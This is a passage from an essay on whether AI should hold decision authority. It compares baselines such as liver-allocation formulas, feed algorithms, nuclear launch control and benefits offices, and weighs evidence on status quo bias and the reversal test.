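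In its first two years, the scheme did well by its stated aims. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and survival after transplants did not get worse. But the reform introduced a national list and a scoring formula at the same time, so comparing the years before and after cannot show how much the formula contributed. A national list ranked by need alone might have achieved much of the gain. Judging whether the formula was a good choice requires comparing it with another rule for the same list, as Allen and colleagues did in their simulation, and not just with the old zones.

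The formula has also needed repair. When NHS Blood and Transplant tried to update its estimates in 2021, it got unexpected results. An investigation pointed to the year of registration that the model used as a reference point, and the service's liver advisory group agreed to replace the earliest year with the period from 2013 to 2016. The new estimates took effect in October 2022, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The choice of reference year can change the order in which patients are offered livers, even though it looks purely technical, as Chicago's grain grades once did. A patient whom the formula underrated before the update had no practical way to find out.

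The score is harder to misuse than a company's AI agent, though. Nobody can move a friend up the list by rewriting an instruction, because changes go through an advisory group whose papers are public and then apply to everyone. The scheme also leaves room for judgment. In 2021, livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still went to centers rather than to named patients, so a center could give one to a young patient whom the score ranked low. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, keeps the national scheme and also lets centers choose among their own patients for some livers from child donors.

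### Social media feeds

No employee picks the posts each user sees, so the alternative to a ranking algorithm is another rule, usually a chronological feed of the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. That feed isn't neutral either, since an account that posts fifty times a day takes up more of it than one that posts once. But the user has at least chosen the accounts, and the company can't quietly favor one of them.

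Most experiments have compared ranked feeds with chronological ones. In a study published in 2023, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. This suggests that the choice between the two feeds matters little for politics.

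In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of both starting to use the algorithm and stopping.

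Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one changed people's political attitudes. Of those who switched, 25% thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also about 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably, and they gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't noticeably change any of these attitudes.

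The algorithm seems to have a lasting effect because it changes which accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed somewhat more conservative posts (17% instead of 15%), more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations (11% instead of 27%). People who started using it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Once they follow these accounts, they keep seeing the posts even if they switch the algorithm off.

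A user who switches to the chronological feed does not get the feed she would have had if she had never used the algorithm, because the algorithm has already helped choose the accounts she follows. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off therefore compares it with a baseline it has partly shaped, and may find no difference even if there was one. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that people change with the tools they use, and here that happens within weeks.

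The finding has limits. The roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, so they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Most participants reported for themselves whether they had kept to their assigned feed. Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not change. The results cover only one summer on X, which can change its algorithm at any time. A shift toward conservative opinions also does not show that the ranked feed is worse, because a conservative might think that it corrected an earlier slant. Users engaged more with the ranked feed but were no more satisfied with their lives.

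A ranked feed can also be compared with a differently ranked feed, not just a chronological one. In another experiment on X, published in 2025, independent researchers used a browser extension to reorder posts within the ranked feed. They moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party up for some users and down for others. Gauthier and colleagues report that this affected how people felt about the other party. A company can therefore change the political effects of its feed while still ranking posts.

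A user who can only choose between the two tabs on X should compare those two feeds. The company that writes the ranking rule, or a regulator that can demand changes to it, has many more options and should compare the current rule with the best available alternative. By that standard, a company cannot defend its algorithm just by showing that it does no more harm than a chronological feed.

### Nuclear launch

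In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. In Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* notes that the United States has long held that AI should assist people in such decisions but not replace them. It also cites a Reuters report that it was uncertain whether talks or concrete action would follow.

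One person, the president, decides how to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, so comparisons with markets or evolution can't support handing that decision to an AI. Supporters would have to show that the AI decides better than a president does. The president might have a few minutes to decide, in the middle of the night, using data that could be wrong, and a machine might well do better under those conditions.

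A government could not safely find out whether an AI would wrongly launch nuclear weapons less often than a leader would. Suppose a leader would launch in response to one false alarm in 1,000, and a company says its AI would do so less often. To be 95% confident of that, the government would have to see the AI handle about 3,000 realistic false alarms without a mistake. It could simulate that many, but it could not know whether the simulations resembled the alarm that eventually came. Bail algorithms are much easier to test, since courts decide thousands of cases and can correct some of their mistakes. Even so, the same algorithm was harsher than the judge in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah. Nobody knows a president's error rate either, but being equally ignorant about both gives a government no reason to hand an irreversible decision to an AI.

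One argument for having nobody choose is that automatic retaliation might deter an attack, because an enemy could not hope to escape it by killing the president or counting on her to hesitate. But an automatic system would also respond to a false alarm, and no one would be in a position to doubt it. That risk has to be weighed against the value of certain retaliation, and a rival country would have to consider it too. Each side therefore has an interest in the other keeping a human in charge, even if it has little faith in that human's judgment.

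The 2024 statement leaves open what human control requires. An AI could assess the warning, estimate the time left and rank the options, and a president with four minutes might simply approve the first one, keeping the decision authority but hardly using it. Judges in Wisconsin departed from the PSA's advice in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it, but they were not under that kind of pressure. AI might do more good by detecting false alarms early, which would give the president more time. A fair test of any proposal to automate the launch decision would compare it with that kind of assistance, because a government can have it without giving up control.

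### The baselines side by side

The table adds pricing, welfare claims and humanity's long-run future to these four domains.

| Domain | Fitting baseline | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | The judges who now decide in that county | A named judge decides each case | The result changes with the judges, the cutoff and the harm of needless bail |
| Donated livers | A national list ranked by another public rule | The old system mixed clinicians' choices with accidents of geography | How many future years of life should count |
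| Social media feeds | A chronological feed for users, the best other ranking for companies and regulators | Nobody picks each post, but a company writes the rule | The algorithm has already changed whom people follow |
| Nuclear launch | A president assisted by AI | A named person decides, and no one can reverse a launch | Nobody can measure either side's error rate |
| Pricing | The market before sellers adopted pricing programs | Nobody sets the general level of prices | Sellers may not have been competing much before |
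| Welfare claims | The office as it works, including appeals | Caseworkers decide some claims and fixed rules decide others | Safeguards that exist on paper may fail in practice |
| Long-run future | Drift, together with the chance that people learn to steer | No generation has chosen the overall direction | Nobody knows how large that chance is |

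## What experiments show about status quo bias

A tenant may accept market rents for twenty years and then campaign against an AI that would charge her the same rent. Step (4) of the baseline argument attributes most of this resistance to status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites experiments on the bias as grounds for suspecting that it causes much of the opposition to enhancing human intelligence. But the tenant might also object because the change would leave her worse off in some way, because she knows too little about the AI, or because she doesn't want its owner to have power over her. To isolate the bias, psychologists offer people the same options and vary only which one is already in place.

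### Changing only which option is in place

The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) reported the first experiments on status quo bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave 486 students, mostly first-year business students, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. One question asked how to divide a safety budget between cars and highways. Among students who were told of no existing budget, 18% chose to spend 70% on cars. That share was 52% among students told that this was the current split, and 16% among those told that a different split was current. Across all the questions, 46 of 66 options were most popular as the status quo, less popular when nothing was in place, and least popular as a change from something else.

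Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarized the results in two equations. If *n* is the share of people who would choose an option when nothing is in place, the share who choose it becomes

- 0.17 + 0.83*n* when it is the status quo, and
- 0.83*n* when another option is.

Two equally popular options would each be chosen by 50% of people if neither were the status quo. If one is the status quo, about 59% choose it. The effect is largest for unpopular options. Becoming the status quo raises an option's share from 10% to about 25%, but only from 90% to 92%.

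The students followed past decisions only in part. In another question, they acted as water commissioners during a drought. Some learned that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, and others were told 300,000. This difference of 200,000 moved the students' average allocation by only 47,000.

A common explanation for status quo bias is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, put the ratio at about two to one for small and moderate sums. This weighting can lead people to keep whichever system they already have. Suppose an AI would save a tenant $50 a month but take away her chance to bargain, which is worth $30 to her. If the loss counts double, she weighs $60 against $50 and keeps the market. If she had started with the AI, she would weigh a $50 loss, counted as $100, against a $30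 gain and keep the AI.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also describe a real case in which the status quo came from an impersonal process. The West German government had to move a small town to make way for a strip mine and offered its residents scores of layouts for the new one. The residents chose a layout very like the old town's winding plan, which had grown up over centuries without anyone designing it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser think the old layout was probably very inefficient for modern life. But people losing their homes may have had good reason to want familiar streets and the same neighbors, and an outsider can't easily distinguish such a preference from bias.

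Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated two questions from the original study with 311 American adults. A year later they asked 316 more people the same two questions and two others from that study. They published their plans before collecting the data. They found the bias in decisions about the safety budget, an inheritance and college jobs, but little or no sign of it in a question about the color of a new car.

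In the exception, changing the car's color takes one word to the dealer, and the buyer knows exactly what she will get. Someone who changes jobs may have to move house and can't be sure of liking the new place. Xiao and colleagues suggest that participants expected such costs and risks even though the questions did not mention them, but their data could not test this. Such expectations can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the inheritance question were told that taxes and fees for changing investments would be insignificant and still tended to keep what they had inherited. Even so, Xiao and colleagues advise caution about claims that the bias is everywhere.

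Kahneman and colleagues describe a survey in which real customers showed a much larger effect. Researchers asked Californian households to choose among six combinations of electricity price and reliability. One of the two groups surveyed already had much more reliable service than the other.

| Current service | Chose to keep it | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 60.2% | 5.7%, with rates 30% lower |
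| Less reliable | 58.3% | 5.8%, with rates 30% higher |

The groups' incomes and electricity use differed little. If households had chosen only by price and reliability, the two groups should have made similar choices. But Kahneman and colleagues concede that people with frequent power cuts may have learned to live with them. A household that has already bought lamps and a camping stove really does gain less from reliable power. People adapt to markets too. A tenant who has learned where to look for apartments and when landlords give discounts would lose the benefit of that knowledge if an AI made the decisions instead.

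Defaults can also affect whether people keep a legal right. Drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between cheaper car insurance that limited their right to sue and a more expensive policy that kept the full right. New Jersey made the cheaper policy the default, and only about 20% of drivers paid for the full right, according to a study that Xiao and colleagues cite. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, 75% kept it. If tenants had to request the right to appeal a city AI's decisions, few might do so, and the city would be wrong to conclude that tenants didn't value it.

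### Omission, existence and caution

People often judge harm more leniently when it results from doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. In the early 1990s the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron used it to explain why some parents refused vaccines. A parent might feel less responsible for a child's death from flu than for one from a vaccine's side effects, and so refuse the vaccine even when the flu was more dangerous.

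Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed this. When they made the risks of the disease and the vaccine equal, clear majorities of both the 103 students and the 192 other adults chose to vaccinate. Their choices depended more on which bad outcome they expected to regret, which led some to favor vaccination and others to oppose it.

The evidence is stronger for moral judgments than for vaccination. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated a classic experiment with 313 people. In one story, a tennis player knows that the salad dressing at a club will make his opponent ill. He either recommends it or says nothing when the opponent orders it. Participants who read that he recommended it judged the harm more intentional, and nearly half a standard deviation more immoral, than those who read that he said nothing.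 In a 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples, Yeung, Yay and Feldman found an average effect of similar size, though with a wide margin of error.

Omission bias usually favors the status quo, because keeping things as they are seldom requires action. But if a contract for an AI rent-setter expires unless the council renews it, status quo bias favors keeping the AI, while omission bias favors letting the contract lapse. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov independently varied whether an option required action and whether it preserved the status quo. They found that people always judged an action that led to the worse result more harshly than an omission that led to the same result.

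This could explain part of the tenant's reaction even if she has no preference for the status quo. The council fails to help her when the market raises her rent, but it harms her when an AI it installed does the same. Whether treating these cases differently is a bias is as much an ethical question as a psychological one, since many moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

People also tend to assume that existing things are good and that older ones are better. The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall call these the existence and longevity biases. They affect what people think of an arrangement even when they have no choice to make about it. A visitor who thinks a city's market must work well because it is two hundred years old shows the longevity bias, though he will never rent a stall there. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases*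 (2016) reports that the two biases depend on how much a person resists change. Age can also be real evidence that a practice works, as with the village that rests its fields one year in three, because an old practice has had more chances to fail if it was bad.

If familiarity shapes attitudes to AI, resistance should fade among people who grow up with it. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, found some support for this idea in four studies with 2,454 people. In one, they told some participants that aerogel, a little-known ultralight material, dated from 15 years before their birth, and told others that it dated from 15 years after. The first group rated its effect on society more favorably. Across a wide range of technologies, people's age when each one appeared also strongly predicted their attitude to it.

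The aerogel result is uncertain. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, tested 396 people and found no significant difference. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 in the original. The margin of error runs from about −0.10 to 0.30, so the result fits either no effect or one as large as the original. In any case, aerogel makes no decisions, and a person could welcome a new insulating material while objecting to a new authority.

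Rational caution can look like bias from the outside. Suppose switching to an AI would save a tenant $40 a month but cost her $600 in fees and lost time. Over a one-year lease she would save only $480, so she should refuse. Over two years she would save $960, so she should accept. A tenant who refuses out of caution will therefore accept if the lease gets longer or the city pays her costs, but to the extent that she is biased, she will still refuse.

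Caution about unknown risks is harder to separate from status quo bias. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) found bias when the odds were clear for one option and unclear for the other, but not when they were clear for both or unclear for both. A familiar market and an untested AI differ in this way, so people might well prefer the market because its risks are better known. But participants also favored the status quo when its odds were the unclear ones. Caution about the unknown would have pushed them toward the alternative, so at least that part of the effect looks like bias.

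### What people think of AI deciders

Research on attitudes to algorithms gives step (4) less support than one might expect, because much of the resistance depends on something other than novelty. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. One task was predicting business students' performance. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. The model was equally new to everyone, so status quo bias cannot explain this difference.

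The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A right of appeal might similarly reassure tenants, though the participants were adjusting forecasts, not challenging decisions about themselves.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite of algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People relied more on the advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight, which made them less accurate. However, the participants kept the final say, and someone who would gladly consult a program about an apartment's value may still object to letting it set her rent.

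In nine studies reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray found that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. People objected partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advice was one of the more promising ways to reduce the objection, but the researchers found the objection difficult to eliminate.

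Proponents of the baseline argument can fairly point out that a market can't think or feel either, so if that is the tenant's reason for rejecting an AI, it gives her no grounds for preferring the market. But Bigman and Gray's participants compared machines with people, so their answers don't show whether they would have raised the same objection if the alternative had been a market.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues pooled 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025) and found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and that the task doesn't require attention to an individual's circumstances. Otherwise they tend to prefer a human. Novelty alone would not produce this pattern, since AI is new to most of these tasks. The pattern also suggests that more capable systems will overcome only some of the resistance. A tenant may accept that an AI knows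 the housing market better than any landlord and still want someone to consider her illness or lost job. Most of the studies predate today's AI agents, which can at least read a letter about such circumstances, so attitudes may have changed.

People sometimes object to impersonal processes that don't involve AI. Keren and Teigen, in *Decisions by Coin Toss* (2010), found that people strongly opposed settling a dilemma by tossing a coin, even when they agreed that no argument favored either side. They objected most when lives were at stake, even if they thought everyone should have the same chance of rescue. Coin tossing is thousands of years old, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain their objection. Some people who object to an AI decider may want a person to take responsibility, and would object to a lottery for the same reason.

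### The comparison nobody has made

According to step (4), people resist AI while accepting the impersonal processes it would replace. A direct test would offer people a choice between an AI and a market, lottery or fixed rule with equally good results, and vary which was already in place. None of these experiments does that, and published tests of this kind are hard to find. The attitude studies compare AI with human judgment, and the status quo experiments are about budgets, jobs and investments.

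Researchers could easily test this by describing a city where a market has set rents for ten years and the council proposes switching to an AI, then describing the same city to other participants with the two systems reversed. A third group would read that both systems were new to the city. Everyone would learn that rents were the same under both systems, that switching was free and that both had long records elsewhere, which would remove most reasons for caution. To control for omission bias, the council would have to vote whichever system it chose. The results would differ depending on the participants' motives.

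| Main motive | AI would replace the market | Market would replace the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | Oppose the AI | Oppose the market |
| Dislike of machine deciders | Oppose the AI | Welcome the market |
| Fear of the AI owner's power | Oppose the AI | Welcome the market |
| Wanting a person to take responsibility | Dissatisfied with both | Dissatisfied with both |

Most people probably have several motives at once, so researchers would measure how much support for the AI rose when it was already in place. They could separate the second motive from the third by telling some participants that the AI's owner could change the rents at will and others that nobody could. Both versions would be equally new, so status quo bias could not explain a difference in support between them.

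### How much of the resistance bias could explain

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations give a rough estimate of what such a test might find. Suppose 20% of tenants support replacing the market with an AI and 80% oppose it. In the equations, that 20% equals 0.83*n*, where *n* is the share who would choose the AI if neither system were in place. So *n* is about 24%, and the other 76% would still choose the market. Status quo bias would account for only 4 of the 80 percentage points of opposition. Even with the AI already in place, 63% would want to replace it with the market.

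The bias matters more in a close contest. If 45% of tenants support the AI, the equations imply that 54% would have supported it if neither system had already been in place. The bias would then have changed the majority's choice, but it would explain only 9 of the 55 percentage points of opposition. By the same calculation, it explains most of the opposition only when fewer than about 29% of people are opposed. So step (4)'s claim that resistance is "mostly" status quo bias would be plausible for an AI that is already popular, but not for one that most people reject.

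These figures come from students making imaginary choices, and the real effect could be much larger. In the electricity survey, about 60% of households with the more reliable service chose it, compared with about 6% of the others. If experience with AI-set rents changed preferences that much, most opposition might disappear within a few years of the system starting. But some of that change would come from tenants adapting to the AI or losing the skills they had used in the market, so their later approval would not show that their earlier objections had been biased.

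## The reversal test applied to AI authority

Experiments can estimate how much status quo bias affects a group, but they cannot show whether a particular opponent's objection to AI is biased. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to help judge individual objections. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would have bad results overall should consider whether decreasing it would too. If she thinks it would, she needs to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If she cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

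The main example is intelligence. Many people think it would be bad to raise everyone's intelligence, even safely, because smarter people might get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Hardly any of them would want to lower it. They must therefore think that today's level is a local optimum, where a small step in either direction makes things worse. Local optima are usually rare. At most levels of intelligence, a small step one way or the other would improve the results, so it would be a coincidence if today's level happened to be an optimum.

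The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the reversal test to its own views. It had misgivings about much longer lives, but it said it would not want shorter ones and denied that the current average lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject.

Bostrom and Ord accept that the present level is sometimes worth keeping, and discuss four possible reasons. The first is that evolution may have found the best value, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body. This argument fails if the tradeoffs have changed or if people want things that selection doesn't favor, as Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge also allows. It also fails if evolution never had time to find the best value. The second reason is the expense of switching. The United States might sensibly keep its customary units for this reason, even if metric ones are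 better. Third, risk can justify leaving things alone if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, but uncertainty alone cannot, since results may also be better than expected. Finally, some people think we have obligations only to people who exist already or will exist whatever we do. On that view there may be no moral reason to create smarter people, or to turn ourselves into very different ones.

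Bostrom and Ord think none of these reasons justifies opposing a modest increase in intelligence. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula, for example, but only once, and the benefits would be permanent.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that there is another way to meet the burden and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors, Bostrom and Ord, thought. He also doubts some of the benefits they expect from enhancement. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people and unable to foresee literature or music. Clarke replies that the tribe would probably live longer, but he sees no good reason to think it would be happier. He also takes seriously the worry that smarter people would still be selfish and parochial,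 and he doubts that biological treatments could change that.

Opponents of AI authority can similarly argue that increasing one thing can do harm when something else does not keep up. Robodebt greatly increased the number of reviews while keeping claimants away from staff. Someone could reasonably oppose that increase without thinking the old number was perfect.

### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which they explain with a story. A poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Almost everyone would want the therapy.

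Years later the poison begins to disappear. As people's brains recover, the average will rise to 105 unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would pour more poison into the water to keep the average at 100. But the therapy would have produced the same average of 105 if there had never been any poison. Someone who would let the average rise therefore has a strong reason to favor the therapy in a world with clean water.

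The story separates two possible meanings of "the status quo": the present average level of intelligence, which the therapy preserves at first, and whatever happens if nobody acts, which later means letting the average rise. Bostrom and Ord argue that people's judgment about letting it rise already takes account of transition costs and risk, because society would have to adjust to smarter people either way. Clarke wrote in 2016 that no philosopher seemed to have applied this second test in print.

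### More automatic decisions, or fewer

Suppose software settles 40% of a benefits office's claims without a person looking at them, and the government wants to raise this to 60%. A claimants' group objects that the results would be bad. To apply the reversal test, the group should ask whether 20% would be better than 40%.

Some members will want people to check more of the decisions that software already makes, perhaps because they have read about Robodebt. These members pass the test, because a preference for the existing arrangement can't explain why they want to change it. They could still be wrong about the results. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass in the same way. He opposes genetic enhancement of children, but he also seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children.

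Other members will not want 20% either, perhaps because they see no point in officials working out every pension by hand. They have to explain why 40% is better than both alternatives, and they may be able to. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 claims depend only on facts in official records, such as a person's age. Software settles these as accurately as a caseworker, for $20 less per claim. In the other 600, software also saves $20 per claim, but its extra mistakes do an average of $50 of harm. Falling to 20% would then waste $4,000 for every 1,000 claims (200 × $20), and rising to 60% would do $6,000 of net harm (200 × $30). The office is at a local optimum because it sorted its claims and automated the easy ones.

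This explanation could go out of date. If a better model reduced the harm from extra mistakes to $10 a claim, automating another 200 claims would bring a net gain of $2,000, and members who still opposed 60% would need a new reason.

The four reasons Bostrom and Ord discuss vary in strength here. Years of complaints and appeals may have adapted the level of automation to the office's needs, but often the level reflects what software could do when the office last bought it. Retraining staff is a one-time cost. The risk of another Robodebt is a serious reason, provided the group also counts the mistakes caseworkers make now. As for the effects on particular people, today's claimants may suffer from the new system's early faults while later claimants get most of the benefit, which could justify a slower change or compensation.

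Equality can also make the status quo a local optimum. Bostrom and Ord point out that if a person has an average level of welfare, making her more or less intelligent would make society less equal. Similarly, if every claimant in a country goes through the same procedure, giving AI more or less authority in a single district would mean treating its residents differently from everyone else.

Members who cannot explain their position have reason to distrust it, but that does not show that 60% would be better. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks the test puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. He argues that campaigners for action on global warming had to produce evidence of the threat, whereas Bostrom and Ord expect people to justify rejecting a technology that is still speculative. He compares this with creationists who demand that biologists prove evolution. Clarke replies that creationists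 ignore overwhelming evidence for evolution, and that opponents of enhancement have no comparable evidence for their view. Nordmann's complaint is also weaker when the technology exists. The government can run its software on old claims and publish the results before it expects the claimants' group to explain anything. If the government only promises that a future system will be accurate, the group can fairly wait for evidence.

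### One figure for several powers

The reversal test works on continuous quantities, such as height or lifespan. Decision authority has several parts, and the percentage of claims decided by AI measures only one of them. Two offices might each automate 40% of claims, but in the first the AI can only approve claims, so a person considers every refusal, while in the second the AI can only refuse them. Claimants have much more to fear from the second office. Someone who wants more automatic approvals and fewer automatic refusals might oppose changing the total in either direction, and the test would wrongly make her look biased.

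She can apply the test to approvals and refusals separately, and then to other parts of the AI's authority, such as the largest sum it may decide on. But Janhonen objects in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that social conditions are so interconnected that testing one quantity at a time can hide the value of people's general resistance to change. For instance, an office that tests each change alone may find that more automatic refusals do little harm while appeals are quick, and that slower appeals do little harm while a person makes the refusals. Making both changes could still do a lot of harm.

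Some parts of authority can't be changed in small steps. For example, claimants either have a right to a human appeal or they don't. Going from 98% to 99% automation leaves a few caseworkers who know how to assess a claim, but going from 99% to 100% may leave none. Bostrom and Ord also concede that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Opposing both 0% and 100% automation is therefore not a sign of bias. This makes the test less useful in the imagined city, where the proposal is to let an AI set every rent.

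One direction may also be harder to reverse than the other. If the office cuts the software's share to 20% and regrets it, it can turn the software back on. If it raises the share to 60% and dismisses its caseworkers, hiring and training new ones could take years. A member of the claimants' group might therefore think that 60% would probably be slightly better and still oppose it for now.

### Ten years after an emergency

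We can apply something like the double reversal test to the same office. Suppose an epidemic left it without caseworkers, so the government gave all the claims to an AI. The AI has decided them for ten years, about as accurately as the caseworkers used to. The emergency is now over. Should the government hand the claims back to caseworkers?

In the story of the poisoned water, the gene therapy kept intelligence where it was, whereas the emergency here raised the AI's authority from nothing to complete control. A closer parallel would be an office that settled 1,000 claims a month until half its staff fell ill. It uses an AI to settle the other 500, and later the staff return. Few people would turn the AI off just to keep the total at 1,000, which suggests that they would have welcomed the extra capacity even without the illness. But the office could use that capacity to give caseworkers twice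 as long for each claim, with the AI preparing the files. So the parallel supports using AI in the office, but not necessarily giving it decision authority.

The looser version is about authority itself, and it can rule out status quo bias but can't establish it. Suppose a woman opposed the AI before the emergency and would hand the claims back to caseworkers afterward. Status quo bias can't explain her opposition, since she prefers caseworkers whichever system is in place. If she would now keep the AI, bias is only one explanation. Perhaps ten years of results have changed her mind. Or perhaps she thinks an office of caseworkers is worth $1 million a year more than the AI, but recruiting and training them would cost $15 million. Switching back would then lose the government $5 million over the next ten years, so she could want to keep the AI now without contradicting her earlier opposition.

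Christian Weidemann, another critic of the double reversal test, has warned that it can confuse the issue, because the real practical question may be how transition costs compare with benefits. His warning fits the benefits office better than the original story. In the original story, letting intelligence rise takes no effort, and people would face the same adjustment as if they had chosen the therapy in the first place. In the office, the emergency destroyed the alternative, and restoring it would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord considered whether people might get used to the therapy while the poison was present, and thought this was unlikely to matter much. Getting used to the system is more likely to matter with an AI that claimants have dealt with for ten years.

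*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) uses a thought experiment to remove the transition costs. A genie offers the British Parliament to switch the country to driving on the right. The genie would reverse the road signs overnight, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on that side. Nebel expects many people to say that Parliament would then have no reason to prefer the left. A similar genie could offer the benefits office a full staff of trained caseworkers by morning. Suppose the woman opposed the AI beforehand, has learned nothing new about how well it works, and still refuses the genie's offer. Status quo bias then becomes a much more likely explanation, unless she thinks people have reason to keep some things because they already exist.

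### Keeping what is valuable

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains this essay, he gives three grounds for the bias. A thing may matter because of its relationship to particular people, because it is the particular valuable thing it is, or because people should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything. He concentrates on the second ground.

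Nebel illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten new ones. Even if the new children are just as good, Job has reason to regret losing the first. Nebel thinks people may likewise have reason to preserve a painting, a culture or a university even if something slightly better could replace it. If so, some status quo bias is rational. An opponent of higher intelligence could answer the reversal test by arguing that a change in either direction would damage an existing way of life that is worth keeping. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for change may still be stronger. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) instead traces the reason for keeping certain things directly to their features, and presents this as a way to avoid status quo bias rather than excuse it.

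Whether this helps opponents of AI authority depends on what the AI would replace. A family that has had the same caseworker for twelve years may suffer a real loss if an AI replaces her, even if it pays them more accurately. A street market where neighbors have met for two centuries could also be worth keeping for its own sake. The general level of rents or a backlog of claims is much harder to value in this way. These are more like the side of the road people drive on, and a tenant has no reason to regret losing a price mechanism just because it was there first.

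This kind of conservatism does not justify preserving injustice either. Nebel points out that harm has no value to preserve, and he thinks stopping it usually matters more than keeping the good things that come with it. A government that valued its welfare office's traditions would still have had to stop Robodebt. Nebel also warns that people may use the principle to rationalize preferring the status quo too often.

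Janhonen defends the bias more generally as a useful form of caution. People cannot foresee all the effects of a change, and an old practice is less likely to cause a catastrophe than an untried one. Someone who can't explain her resistance may therefore still be right, as the village that rests its fields may be. But this defense gives no way to identify which unexplained feelings to trust, and caution can preserve a harmful practice as easily as a good one. After ten years of AI decisions, the same caution would also count in favor of keeping the AI.

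### Support for whatever is in place

Step (4) of the baseline argument is that people accept markets and bureaucracies, and that their resistance to AI is mostly status quo bias. These two claims undermine each other, because if people tend to favor whatever is already in place, the same bias partly explains their acceptance of markets. A proponent of AI authority cannot count a tenant's twenty years of paying market rents as sincere approval and then dismiss her campaign against the AI as bias. The stronger he thinks the bias is, the less weight he can give her acceptance of the market as evidence that markets are acceptable.

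The reversal test can also be applied to markets and bureaucracies. Suppose a city leaves 70% of its rents to the market and controls the rest. A council member who opposes both 60% and 80% owes the same kind of explanation as the claimants' group. So does a minister who wants caseworkers to have neither more discretion nor less. Bostrom and Ord suspect that their test may change fewer opinions about economic policy than about human enhancement. They suggest that people may be less biased about economic policy because they have more experience of changing it. If they are right, status quo bias gives markets less undeserved support than it would give an unchanging human trait, but probably still some.

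Once an AI was in place, status quo bias would begin to favor it. After ten years, restoring caseworkers would seem the risky change, and people proposing it would face the questions about cost and disruption that the AI's supporters once faced. Claimants would know how to word a letter to the AI, and younger ones would never have spoken to a caseworker. Even step (1) would favor the AI, because the default would now be for the AI to keep making decisions. A survey finding that 80% of claimants wanted to keep the AI would therefore be weak evidence that adopting it had been right.

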